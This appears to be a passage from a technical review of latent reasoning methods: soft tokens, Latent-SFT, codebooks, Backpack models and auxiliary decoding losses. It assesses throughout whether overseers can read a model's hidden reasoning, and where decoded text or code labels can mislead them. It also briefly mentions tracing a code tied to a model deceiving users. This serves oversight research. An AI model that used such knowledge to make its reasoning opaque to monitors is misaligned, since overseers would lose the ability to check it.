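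Deng and colleagues point out that a few directions account for most of the variation among embeddings. But a weighted sum of embeddings can extend far in the other directions if the weights are large enough. In the toy model, the vector (5, −5, 0) is far from every word, yet it equals 2.5 times "thirty" minus 2.5 times "forty". An overseer could hardly interpret a negative amount of "forty" as a candidate for the next step.

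The method Deng and colleagues use is stricter than their definition. Like Soft Thinking, it takes the weights from a softmax, so they are all positive and add to one. The resulting vectors lie in the convex hull of the embeddings, the region the embeddings enclose. In the toy model, the first number of a soft token can never exceed 2, so (5, −5, 0) is impossible.

This restricts the vectors, but a single vector can still have more than one reading. If the toy vocabulary also contained "seventy", with the embedding (1, 1, 1), an equal mixture of "thirty" and "forty" would give exactly the same vector. The model would then receive the same input whether its prediction was split evenly between those two words or the token was simply "seventy". In Llama 3.2 1B, there are at least 126,207 independent ways to shift the weights of a soft token without changing the vector (128,256 weights, minus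 the 2,048 numbers in the vector that must stay fixed, minus one because the weights must add up to one).

An overseer can avoid part of this problem by recording the weights when the software computes them. The next step still receives only the vector, so the weights show what one step produced but may not show how the next step uses it.

A flat mixture also satisfies the constraint, even though it doesn't represent any single word. Equal weights on the four original toy words give (0.25, 0.25, 0). Projecting this vector back onto the vocabulary gives "thirty" and "forty" 34% each, "plus" 20% and "dog" 12%, which suggests a preference for numbers even though the weights were equal. A soft token's readability therefore depends on how concentrated its weights are, which the constraint does not control.

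### Do ordinary models use more than the top word?

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested plain Soft Thinking on three 32-billion-parameter models and eight benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 2.3 to 6.4 percentage points lower than that of ordinary reasoning with randomly drawn tokens.

To find out why, they collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B. They compared the model's predictions when steps were run with the whole soft token, with only its top word, and with only its second word. The soft token and the top word nearly always led to the same prediction, while the second word often led to a completely different one. These results fit a model that follows the word with more weight, and they contradict the straight-line approximation.

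They also looked for where the second word loses its influence. They picked steps where the two top words led in different directions, set their weights to 60% and 40%, and applied the logit lens. Words associated with both appeared in the first two or three layers, but after that, words associated with the first dominated. Soft Thinking therefore behaves much like always choosing the most likely token, which tends to produce generic and repetitive text.

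Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, reached the same conclusion with a different test. At regular intervals during Soft Thinking, they replaced the current soft token with its top word and compared the hidden states with and without the replacement. In QwQ-32B, the average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. A few very large dimensions can push this measure close to 1 even if the rest of the states differ, so the logit lens readings, which convert hidden states into word probabilities, are better evidence. In the middle layers, the KL divergence between the readings with and without the replacement was only about 0.0001.

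One reason is that the soft tokens usually had nearly all their weight on one word. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used entropy to measure how spread out the weights were. Entropy is zero when one word has all the weight and 0.69 when two words split it evenly. The average in QwQ-32B was 0.18, about the same as a split of 96% to 4%. When the weight was more evenly split, it was usually between prepositions or punctuation marks, such as two kinds of opening bracket, and rarely between ways to solve the problem.

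But the readings still collapsed when the researchers gave 3, 10 or 15 words equal weight. In the middle layers, the hidden states again came close to those for the word the model had originally ranked first. Equal weights contain no information about which word that was, so the model presumably got it from the earlier text.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues think the cause is ordinary training, which rewards a model for committing to one next token. They fed equal mixtures of random words to versions of Pythia-1B, a small open model, saved at different points in its training. The model's predictions were very uncertain early on and became more confident as training continued.

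These results cast doubt on the accuracy gain that Zhang and colleagues reported. QwQ-32B's gain on AIME 2024, from 76.9% to 83.3%, amounts to about two problems, and they reported the best of several early-stopping settings. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues repeated the test, accuracy was 77.3% with ordinary tokens and about 76% with soft tokens, though the soft-token solutions were 7% to 12% shorter.

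The collapse makes plain Soft Thinking almost as easy for an overseer to read as a chain of thought, because the top words capture nearly everything each soft token passes on. But the model gains little over writing the words themselves.

Wu and colleagues improved accuracy by adding Gumbel noise. The software adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability, divides by the temperature and applies softmax again. The random numbers are distributed so that each token gets the largest weight exactly as often as an ordinary draw would select it. For state B, if the random number for "thirty" is higher by 1 and the temperature is 0.5, the even split becomes about 88% to 12%. With this noise, average accuracy was 0.4 to 1 percentage points higher than with ordinary tokens. Much of the improvement over plain Soft Thinking probably comes from restoring the randomness of drawing a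 token.

### How Latent-SFT trains soft tokens

The studies of Soft Thinking used models that had never learned to work with mixtures. Deng and colleagues trained models to do so with a method called Latent-SFT:

1. They cut each written solution into segments of two or four tokens and put a placeholder after each one. A mask lets the placeholder attend only to the question and the reasoning written so far, so its hidden state has to summarise them.
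2. They project this hidden state onto the vocabulary, apply softmax and use the results as weights for averaging the embeddings. The average is the latent thought.
3. They train the model to write the remaining steps and the answer from the question and the thoughts so far. A second mask hides the earlier written steps, so the thoughts have to carry what the rest of the solution needs.
4. They train the model to produce the thoughts by itself, without a written solution to summarise.

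In the crossword and sudoku problem, the first step of the solution, 10 × 3 = 30, might become three thoughts, placed after "10 ×", "3 =" and "30,". From the third thought on, the model has to work out 30 + 40 without seeing the 30 in the text.

The loss for step 4 has two terms:

loss = average KL(noisy target weights, model's weights) + average error on the answer

The target weights come from step 2. Deng and colleagues add fresh Gumbel noise to them each time so that the model doesn't memorise one exact mixture for each problem. They also keep the embeddings fixed, so the vector for "thirty" does not move during this training.

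### What Latent-SFT gains in accuracy

On four sets of school arithmetic problems, the version with segments of two tokens gave these average results for Llama 3.2 1B:

| Form of reasoning | Accuracy | Average reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Written tokens | 53.8% | 56.5 |
| Latent-SFT | 55.8% | 10.3 |
| Latent-SFT with raw hidden states | 47.7% | 10.1 |

The chains were 5.5 times shorter than written reasoning and slightly more accurate. The last row gives the result when Deng and colleagues skipped the averaging in step 2 and used the hidden states directly. Accuracy fell by about eight percentage points, so keeping the latent thoughts closer to words also helped the model here. The researchers suggest this is because the model's first layers learned to process embeddings, and raw hidden states are distributed very differently.

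Removing other parts of the method also lowered accuracy, to 53.2% without the noise, 52.2% without the second mask and 48.9% without the first. Using segments of four tokens shortened the chains to 5.6 steps, but accuracy was 52.4%, below that of written reasoning. In the 3-billion-parameter version of the model, the method's advantage over written reasoning was smaller, at 62.7% against 62.2%.

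The comparison with other latent methods is less reliable. Deng and colleagues list CODI at 13.3% on GSM8k problems with Llama 3.2 1B, about a third of what it scored with the same model in the December 2025 tests.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, on harder problems. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style questions.

| Form of reasoning | MATH-500 accuracy | Steps | AIME 2024 accuracy | Steps |
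|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written tokens | 73.8% | 2,766 | 17.7% | 4,016 |
| Latent-SFT | 79.8% | 759 | 19.2% | 1,484 |
| Latent-SFT with raw hidden states | 67.8% | 698 | 7.8% | 1,509 |

Deng and colleagues limited every chain to about 4,000 tokens, and the written chains on AIME averaged 4,016, so nearly all of them must have hit the limit. Another study let a much smaller model from the same family, with 1.5 billion parameters, write over 16,000 tokens per AIME problem, and it scored 30.6% on AIME 2024 and 84.6% on MATH-500. The results in the table therefore show that Latent-SFT does better than written reasoning within a tight token limit, but not that it would do better without one.

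### Can people read the trained thoughts?

One of the test problems asks how much Janet earns if her ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses 3 and then another 4, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The reference solution is 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. The top tokens of the model's latent thoughts were "47", "000", "9218" and "18", with formatting marks in between, and the model then correctly answered 18. A reader who knew the solution might split "9218" into 9, 2 and 18, but Deng and colleagues describe these tokens as unintelligible to humans.

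More of the written solution appeared further down the lists of each thought's likeliest tokens. Deng and colleagues used lists of up to 300 tokens and counted how many tokens from the matching written segment appeared in each list. For almost every problem, the average was more than one per thought.

Even with the whole list, an overseer wouldn't know the order. If a thought gives high weights to "9" and "2", the model may be working with 9 and then 2, or it may be undecided between them. The average doesn't show which in a form a person can read. The training makes the first meaning likely, because each thought has to summarise a run of tokens, but Deng and colleagues argue that the thoughts also represent alternatives.

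### Do the thoughts hold three or four solutions at once?

To test this, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to the test problems and removed those that were too similar to one another. They then scored how well each solution fitted the latent thoughts:

1. For each thought, add up the weights of the solution's tokens at that point, counting only the 100 likeliest tokens.
2. Average the logarithms of these sums over all the thoughts.
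3. Apply softmax to the averages, which gives each solution a share P.

The effective number of solutions is

N = exp(−Σ P × log P)

N is 1 if one solution has the whole share and 4 if four solutions have equal shares. The average N was between 3 and 4, and the second-best solution's share was on average more than 0.6 times the best one's. Deng and colleagues count any N above 1.7 as evidence of parallel reasoning, to allow for solutions that partly overlap.

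That allowance may be too small. Suppose a model follows a single solution and puts 80% of the weight on that solution's next token at every thought. Three alternative solutions have the same tokens at five-sixths of the thoughts. At the rest, their tokens differ and get 5% of the weight each. The followed solution then gets a share of 35% and each alternative 22%. N is 3.9, and the second-best share is 0.63 times the best, so this model would match both reported results without exploring solutions in parallel. The real alternatives may overlap less than this. Scoring a model that writes out only one solution would show how much of the result comes from overlap.

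Rizvi-Martel and colleagues changed or removed the latent thoughts and observed what happened, which gave them measures that are harder to satisfy by accident. They tested Coconut on the ProsQA logic puzzles, but did not test Latent-SFT. When they removed the thoughts from four pretrained models that had learned Coconut, with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. In GPT-2, the final answer also dominated the decoded thoughts from the first step. The models had learned a shortcut, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe also observed.

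Only models trained from scratch showed superposition. These were small models with a 40-token vocabulary, trained only on a simplified version of ProsQA. Their thoughts gave high probability to the correct next category but also substantial probability to other categories one step away. Removing the latent thoughts reduced a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. If these puzzles had two possible answers, as ordinary ProsQA puzzles do, 13.8% is far worse than guessing, so removing the thoughts may also have disrupted the model in other ways.

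The size of the vectors mattered more than the number of layers. Of two models with about 15 million parameters each, one with two layers and 768 numbers per vector reached 96.0%, while one with twelve layers and 320 numbers per vector reached 72.4%. The twelve-layer model scored 70.0% without its thoughts, so it barely used them.

The small vocabulary may also help. With 40 tokens and 768 dimensions, the embeddings can all be linearly independent, so no two mixtures have to share a vector. This can't be the whole explanation, because 40 embeddings can also be independent in 64 dimensions, and models of that width never exceeded 68.3%.

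The evidence for superposition therefore comes from models that differ from Latent-SFT in almost every way, and the evidence against it comes from models that never learned to use mixtures or could solve the task without them. Researchers could test Latent-SFT directly by replacing each thought with its top word. If accuracy stayed at 55.8%, the model would not need the other words in the mixture. A large drop would show that it does, and researchers could then remove only the tokens that belong to alternative solutions to see whether it needs those.

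### Training soft tokens with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries each problem several times, and training makes the choices behind successful attempts more likely. This requires randomness and a record of what the model chose. Plain soft tokens have no randomness, since the same question always leads to the same mixtures.

*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) solved this by adding random noise to each soft token, about a third as large as a typical embedding. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems, without written solutions to copy. Accuracy on a single attempt was about the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) was usually higher. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained on one set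 of maths problems, pass@32 on MATH-500 was 82.2%, compared with 78.7% after ordinary training.

The trained models generally did best when they went back to reasoning in ordinary tokens. A developer could therefore use soft tokens only during training and still have a written chain of thought to monitor. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) also uses mixtures mainly to add variety during training, then switches to ordinary tokens.

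Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2025) kept using soft tokens after training in *SofT-GRPO*. They point out that adding noise to the vector makes credit hard to assign, because many sets of weights give the same vector and it is unclear which token's probability to raise. They instead add Gumbel noise to the weights and record the noisy value for every token. This also keeps each thought inside the convex hull of the word embeddings, which adding noise to the vector does not. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, average accuracy rose by only 0.13 percentage points on a single attempt and by 2.19 points on pass@32.

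*A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2026) treats the link to words as a limitation. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its method mixes vectors from a learned set of 12,288 instead of from about 150,000 token embeddings. The vectors start as copies of the embeddings of the tokens most common in mathematical text, but reinforcement learning can then change them. On five maths benchmarks, the method's average pass@32 was 86.2%, compared with 85.2% for SofT-GRPO, but its accuracy on a single attempt was lower, at 57.3% against 61.4%.

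The smaller set also limited the model outside mathematics. On a programming test, the model solved 54.0% of problems on a single attempt with the smaller set, and 70.0% when Koriagin and colleagues switched it back to mixtures of the full vocabulary.

An overseer could still label each learned vector with the word it started from. Koriagin and colleagues report that the vectors changed very little, and that restoring the originals reduced single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 28.7% to 28.3%. The labels were therefore probably still accurate when this training run ended. In a longer run, the vectors could change enough to make the labels inaccurate, as in the pen-counting example, because the training rewarded only correct answers.

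## Does choosing from a learned codebook make a model's states readable?

A codebook is a fixed-size list of vectors created in training, and the model can only pass on vectors from that list. These vectors, called codes, don't start from words, whereas soft tokens are built from words and the learned vectors of Koriagin and colleagues start as copies of word embeddings. An overseer can count how often the model uses each code, search old conversations for it and switch it off. But codes are numbered, not named, so people have to label each one by looking at texts in which the model used it or by training a decoder, and the label may be wrong for other texts.

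### How vector quantisation works

Vector quantisation replaces a vector with the nearest code in the codebook. The table shows an invented codebook of three codes and their squared distances from two hidden states.

| Code | Vector | Distance from (1.8, 0.3, 1) | Distance from (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 1) | 0.13 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 2, 1) | 6.13 | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, −2) | 12.33 | 11 |

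The first state becomes code 1, so the next part of the model receives (2, 0, 1). The second, state B from the toy model, is equally far from codes 1 and 2, so the software has to pick one. The tie between "thirty" and "forty" then disappears, as it does when the software draws a token. Training could preserve the tie by moving a code to (1, 1, 1), but that code would then mean "thirty or forty", which isn't a word in the vocabulary.

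Training works out how a tiny change in each number would affect the error. A tiny change in a hidden state almost never changes which code is nearest, so the layers before the codebook would learn nothing. Developers get around this with the straight-through estimator:

output = h + fixed(c − h)

Here h is the hidden state, c is the nearest code, and training treats anything inside fixed( ) as a constant. The output equals c, but the training signal reaches h as if nothing had replaced it. This approximation gets worse as h and c move apart, so many designs add two penalties:

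‖fixed(h) − c‖² + β × ‖h − fixed(c)‖²

The first moves the code towards the state. The second moves the state towards the code, and β sets its strength.

Codes can also fall out of use. Training updates only the codes that the model chooses, so a code that starts far from every hidden state may never be updated. To prevent this, developers can start the codes at the centres of clusters of real hidden states, or add random noise to each state so that the model sometimes chooses a neighbouring code.

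### How much information can a choice carry?

If a model picks k different codes from K and their order doesn't matter, the choice carries at most

log₂( K! / (k! × (K − k)!) ) bits

For a codebook of 10,000 codes, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, give these limits, rounded up:

| What the model passes on | Bits |
|---|---|
| 1 code | 14 |
| 8 codes | 91 |
| 100 codes | 804 |
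| An unconstrained vector of 1,024 numbers, 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| An unconstrained vector of 1,024 numbers, 16 bits each | 16,384 |

A tight limit helps an overseer because less information can go unnoticed. Faint activations in an ordinary vector can carry something important, but a code the model did not choose contributes exactly zero. People could perhaps label 10,000 codes, but not the roughly 2⁹¹ combinations of eight, so the labels are useful only if a code means much the same thing whichever other codes appear with it.

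### Adding codebooks to a trained model

Tamkin and colleagues inserted codebooks into models that could already predict text, then trained them further. Each codebook replaces the state it receives with the sum of the k codes closest to it by cosine similarity. Their largest model was the 410-million-parameter Pythia, which has 24 layers of 16 attention heads. In the version they studied most, each head had its own codebook and used eight codes at a time.

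One head normally outputs 64 numbers, or 1,024 bits at 16 bits each, and the codebook cuts this to 91 bits. But all 384 heads together can still carry about 35,000 bits per token, so the whole model is much less constrained than a single head. Information from earlier text had to pass through codes, but this version had no codebooks on its MLPs, so whatever they then added did not.

The codebooks made the model less accurate. After further training on Wikipedia, the ordinary model predicted the next token correctly 50.5% of the time and the codebook model 46.7%. An ordinary model with only 160 million parameters scored 46.8%. Using 64 codes per head instead of eight raised accuracy to 48.4%. The codebooks also roughly halved the speed of text generation, even with a fast search for the nearest codes.

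Tamkin and colleagues first checked what codes meant using an artificial language whose structure they knew. It had 100 two-digit states, such as 40 or 59, each with ten possible next states. A small model learned codes that were active on particular states. When one of these codes was active, its state was present 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. When the researchers replaced the MLP codes for one state with those for another, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to what could follow the new state.

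This readable model was much worse at the task, though. It used one code at a time, and only 64% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97% for a model without codebooks. A version that used 128 codes at a time reached 96%. Each codebook had 10,000 codes, but only 11 to 3,071 of them were active on the test data. Starting with fewer codes made the model less accurate, so the unused codes may help during training.

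Ordinary text came with no list of correct labels for the codes, so Tamkin and colleagues collected passages in which a code was active and looked for a pattern. A code that appeared around "candle", "matches" and "lighters", for instance, might have to do with fire. They then tested some of these labels by switching codes on while the model generated text. With football codes active, the share of texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95%, and the model continued the opening "The war was fought" with text about an American football league. With video game codes active, the share that mentioned video games rose from 2.5% to 75%. The researchers identified topics by keyword, so any text containing "player" or "league" counted as football.

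These experiments show that the codes affect what the model writes, but they don't show that each code has one meaning. One code for fighting was active on the word "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it. Other codes had no visible pattern. To reach 75% for video games, the researchers switched on four codes in different heads, so switching off one of them might not remove the topic. In the upper layers of the artificial-language model, several states shared a code if similar states could follow them, so a label such as "state 40" could be too narrow.

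### Backpack models and their word senses

The vectors in a Backpack language model also come from a fixed list, but each has a known effect on the vocabulary. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave every token 16 sense vectors that stay the same in every text. An ordinary transformer reads the text and computes a weight for each sense of each token so far. The model adds up the weighted sense vectors and multiplies the total by the unembedding matrix:

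score of word v = Σ weight × (sense vector · vector for v)

If a sense of "bank" scores 4 for "loan" and has a weight of 0.5, it adds exactly 2 to the score of "loan". Projecting a sense onto the vocabulary gives its whole effect because no layers follow, unlike with the logit lens on a middle layer. For "science", the top words included "fiction" for one sense, "replication" for another and "settled" for a third.

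Hewitt and colleagues' Backpack model needed 170 million parameters to match the loss of an ordinary transformer with 124 million, and nearly all of the extra parameters were in the sense vectors. The Backpack predicted the last word of long passages better than the transformer, but it scored 76.3% on a grammar test, compared with the transformer's 81.9%.

Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, compared transformers and Backpacks of equal size. With 70 million parameters, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 21.1 for a transformer and 24.6 for a Backpack. Their version of the Backpack, which allows negative weights so that the context can count against a sense, reached 23.5. A smaller transformer with the same eight layers as the Backpack's weighting network scored 23.4. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from using parameters for senses instead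 of more layers, and little from having to add the senses up. At 350 million parameters, the transformer still did better, with a perplexity of 18.0 compared with 20.0 for their version.

A developer can edit a sense once and change the model's behaviour in every text that uses the word. Hewitt and colleagues found that the tenth sense of nouns such as "nurse" and "CEO" favoured "he" or "she". In simple prompts with one profession, the model gave one pronoun on average 4.34 times the probability of the other. Removing the sense lowered this ratio to 2.88, and reducing the sense by an amount tuned for each noun lowered it to 2.16. A similar edit to an ordinary transformer's embeddings lowered its ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72. The researchers also replaced "Apple" with "HP" in the senses of "MacBook", and the model then wrote about the MacBook as an HP product.

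To test whether the contributions add up exactly to the score, Skianis and colleagues removed the ten largest, one at a time, at 300 positions in a text. Each removal changed the score by the predicted amount. When they added a small network after the sum, the predictions were typically off by 43% to 48%.

A Backpack's output can be traced to a weighted sum of word senses, but an ordinary transformer computes the weights. Suppose a Backpack is asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. It can only add up senses of words in the question, such as "legs" and "webs". If it works out "spider", it does so inside the weighting network, and the senses don't reveal that step. The senses can also be hard to name. Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and that a list of top words shows only a small part of what a sense does.

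### Replacing part of a written solution with codes

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Token Assorted*, applied codebooks to the reasoning itself. They trained an encoder to turn every 16 tokens of a solution into one of 1,024 codes, and a decoder to turn the codes back into text. They then added the codes to the vocabulary as new tokens and trained language models on solutions in which codes replaced a randomly varying number of the opening tokens, up to 256. When asked how many ways there are to choose 2 things from 15, one model wrote codes 888, 744, 196, 92 and 557, then continued in ordinary notation to the correct answer, 105.

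The table gives average results on seven sets of maths problems.

| Model | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, codes and text | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.1% | 17.8% | −21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.2% | 28.1% | −20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4% | 37.9% | −10% |

Accuracy depends heavily on leaving part of the written solution as text. When Su and colleagues replaced all of it with codes, the largest model's accuracy fell to 15.0%.

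Su and colleagues acknowledge that opaque codes may raise safety concerns, but argue that their decoder reduces these concerns by turning the codes into text. However, one choice from 1,024 codes carries 10 bits, while 16 tokens from Llama's vocabulary can carry up to about 270 bits. Real text carries much less than that because it is predictable, but the decoder still has to fill in a lot of detail. It also receives the question, so it can take suitable names and numbers from it. An overseer who reads a sensible sentence can't tell how much of it came from the code.

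### Reasoning almost entirely in codes

In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the whole written solution with codes. They first turn each solution into an image of its text, because DeepSeek-OCR2, an existing model for reading documents, can compress such images into few vectors. They then replace each vector with a code from a codebook of 10,000 codes, which starts from clusters and uses added noise. During this stage, a decoder learns to rebuild the written solution from the codes.

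The language model then learns to use the codes in three stages:

1. **Alignment.** The researchers freeze the language model and train only two small maps between its vectors and the codebook's. The training text consists of the codes for a solution followed by the solution in words.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The model learns to read a question, produce the codes and then give the answer.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model tries each problem 32 times. It earns a reward for a correct answer and smaller rewards for the right format and for codes whose decoded text leads a second, frozen model to the correct answer.

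During fine-tuning, the decoder keeps learning to translate the codes into text, but its errors do not change the language model. In reinforcement learning, the decoded text does influence the language model, because the last reward favours codes whose text helps a frozen model solve the problem. This reward is an imperfect test of the text, since the frozen model also sees the question and may solve the problem without help.

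The first three rows below are for Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model that also accepts images, and the last is for the 8-billion-parameter version. GSM-Hard consists of GSM8k problems with larger numbers, and MultiArith is a set of easier problems.

| Test | No reasoning | Codes | Written steps | Average length, codes | Average length, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 26.2% | 63.3% | 81.2% | 6.5 | 127.3 |
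| GSM-Hard | 9.5% | 18.3% | 53.4% | 7.0 | 191.1 |
| MultiArith | 85.6% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 4.3 | 59.1 |
| MATH-500 | 33.5% | 54.0% | 69.4% | 29.5 | 310.6 |

The codes are far shorter than written solutions. Models using them score much higher than models that don't reason, but well below models that write out their steps on harder problems. The comparison also favours the codes, because only the models using them had reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, those models scored 48.0% on GSM8k and 39.8% on MATH-500. In a 2-billion-parameter model, however, codes scored higher than written steps on MATH-500, at 34.0% against 29.2%.

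The reward for helpful decoded text raised accuracy on GSM8k from 59.6% to 63.3%, but made no difference on MultiArith. Increasing the codebook from 2,500 to 10,000 codes helped on all four sets of school problems, but increasing it to 40,000 did not.

Some of the decoded solutions are easy to follow. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find his weekly distance. The decoder gave 3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540, but in miles instead of metres. The reference solution starts with the total number of sprints, 9. The model may have used the decoded steps, or the decoder may have produced plausible steps that the model didn't use. In other examples, the decoder changed Eliza to Ethan and Tom to Sarah. Chang and colleagues call such errors inconsequential because the arithmetic is right, but they do not measure how often the decoder gets the arithmetic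 wrong.

### When does a label hold for new texts?

A code can be useful even if nobody knows what it means. If investigators find that a certain code was active whenever a model deceived a user, they can search millions of conversations for that code, then switch it off and see what changes. With unconstrained vectors, they would first have to decide how similar two states must be to count as a match.

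To read what a model is thinking, an overseer needs to know what its codes mean. The word "thirty" had a meaning before anyone trained the model, so people can check whether the model uses it in that sense. Code 888 has no earlier meaning to check against, so people have to label it by summarizing the examples they looked at or by using a decoder trained on a particular set of solutions.

Skianis and colleagues describe an explanation that fits one word but not the wider data. In a sentence about finance, their model gave the river sense of "bank" a weight of −0.50, which suggests that negative weights cancel the wrong meaning of a word. If that were their main role, removing them should do the most damage after words with many meanings. Removing all the negative weights raised perplexity from 23.5 to 350, but the damage was slightly smaller after words with eight or more meanings than after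 words with only one.

Chang and colleagues' decoder had trouble with a problem from GSM-Hard, whose numbers are larger than those in ordinary school problems. A lemon tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to keep, and it grows 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each. The question is how many years it takes to start making money. The model correctly answered 1, but the decoded reasoning, which multiplied 90 by $1.50 to get $135 and then multiplied that by 12, doesn't explain that answer. Chang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the decoder. Another possibility is that the model never needed the codes, since a tree that earns over $3 million in its first year obviously pays for itself.

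To show that a label holds more widely, researchers should write it down before looking at new texts from a different source. For example, if a code labelled "fire" is active in 200 news articles and 180 of them are about fires, its precision is 90%. But if the collection contains 600 articles about fires, the code is active in only 30% of them, so an overseer could not conclude from its absence that the model wasn't thinking about fire. Tamkin and colleagues tested some of their labels for ordinary text by writing search patterns for them, such as one for years beginning with 2. They chose codes that already looked easy to interpret and wrote the patterns to fit, which they acknowledge may have biased the results in the codes' favour.

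The label should also predict what happens when researchers intervene on the model as it reads the new texts. Switching off the "fire" code should make the model worse at predicting words about fire than at predicting other words, relative to its normal performance on each, and switching off a random code that is active equally often should not have this effect.

A decoder needs a different check, because it may be drawing its output from the question rather than the codes. Researchers could keep the question about James and give the decoder the codes from an unrelated problem. If it still wrote about three sprints of 60 metres, its text would be little evidence of what the codes contain. They could also put the same code into solutions to many different questions and see whether it keeps decoding to the same kind of step. Neither Su and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues report such a test.

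## What do auxiliary decoding losses change in a latent thought?

Coconut and CODI reward latent thoughts for leading to the right answer, and any readable words are a by-product. A developer can also reward readability directly, by adding a loss that falls when a decoder can write out the reasoning from the thoughts. In small models, this auxiliary decoding loss usually improves accuracy, and the decoder can then write out whole equations from single thoughts. But the decoder may have supplied part of an equation itself, and the thought may contain information that the decoder leaves out.

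### The combined objective and where its gradients go

The training objective has two terms:

loss = error(answer, given the question and all thoughts) + λ × Σ error(step k, given thought k)

The number λ is the weight on the decoding term. Each error is the negative log probability of the correct text, computed token by token.

Training reduces the loss by working backwards from each error to calculate the gradient, which gives how every number that contributed to the error should change. The answer term's gradient passes into the thoughts and the weights that produced them. The decoding term's gradient passes through the decoder into the thought, and then into the reasoning model. Each thought is also an input to the next one, so an error on step 3 also changes how the model produces thoughts 1 and 2.

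A developer can cut this path by giving the decoder fixed(thought k), which training treats as a constant. The error then changes only the decoder.

Suppose a thought in the toy model is state B, in which "thirty" and "forty" tie, and the correct text is "thirty". The decoder is the set of word vectors. The table shows one training step of size 0.5, applied either to the thought or to the decoder.

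| What training changes | Thought | Decoder's vector for "thirty" | Probability of "thirty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) | 50% |
| Only the thought | (1.51, 0.51, 1.01) | (2, 0, 1) | 88% |
| Only the decoder | (1, 1, 1) | (2.25, 0.25, 1.25) | 81% |

The decoded text improves in both cases, but in the last row the thought is unchanged and the decoder has learned to decode it as "thirty". Someone who saw only the decoded text could not tell the two cases apart.

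Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested what happens when the gradient does reach the model. Dingeto trained small linear readers to predict chosen facts from the hidden states, and used their errors to train the model too. Dingeto then discarded these readers and fitted new ones, to check that the model hadn't merely adapted to the originals. On artificial stories with known facts, the new readers recovered the chosen facts every time. In Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text, new readers detected which of 64 chosen words were present with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the extra training. (AUC is the chance that a reader ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) The model became only slightly worse at predicting text.

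A reader trained after the fact can only use what the thoughts already contain. iter.ca's informal *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describe an attempt to train a reader to answer questions about the thoughts of a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B. The reader's interpretations were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, it answered 72, the final answer. The notes attribute this to the reader's training tasks, which all involved the final answer, so a better reader might have found more in the same thoughts.

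*CoLT* (2026) combines the two arrangements. The decoder's errors shape the thoughts during training, but a second loss pulls the decoder's own states towards the thoughts without changing the thoughts. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) compares an auxiliary decoder with a loss on the steps as decoded by the model's own output head, which vocabulary projection also uses. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) drops the separate loss term for the answer, so the same decoder produces both the steps and the answer.

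### SIM-CoT: one written step for each thought

*SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a decoding loss to Coconut and CODI. A decoder with the same architecture as the reasoning model receives one latent thought (a pair of vectors in the Coconut version), without the question or the other thoughts, and has to write the matching step of the gold trace. In the crossword and sudoku problem, it would have to write 10 × 3 = 30 from the first thought alone. The loss trains both the decoder and the reasoning model. Developers remove the decoder after training, so answering a question takes no more computation than before, and they can reattach it when they want to read the thoughts.

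The table gives accuracy on GSM8k. The models in the last column wrote out their steps as bare equations.

| Model and method | Without SIM-CoT | With SIM-CoT | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CODI | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
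| Llama 3.1 8B, CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

Coconut gained much more from the decoder than CODI did. This may be because CODI already trains the same weights to write out the steps, so the decoder had less to add. The gain over CODI on GPT-2 is 4.3 points in the paper's introduction but 0.6 in its detailed results. Only GPT-2 with Coconut beat written steps, and it used 12 tokens per problem instead of 28. In the two largest models, written steps stayed 7 to 9 points ahead.

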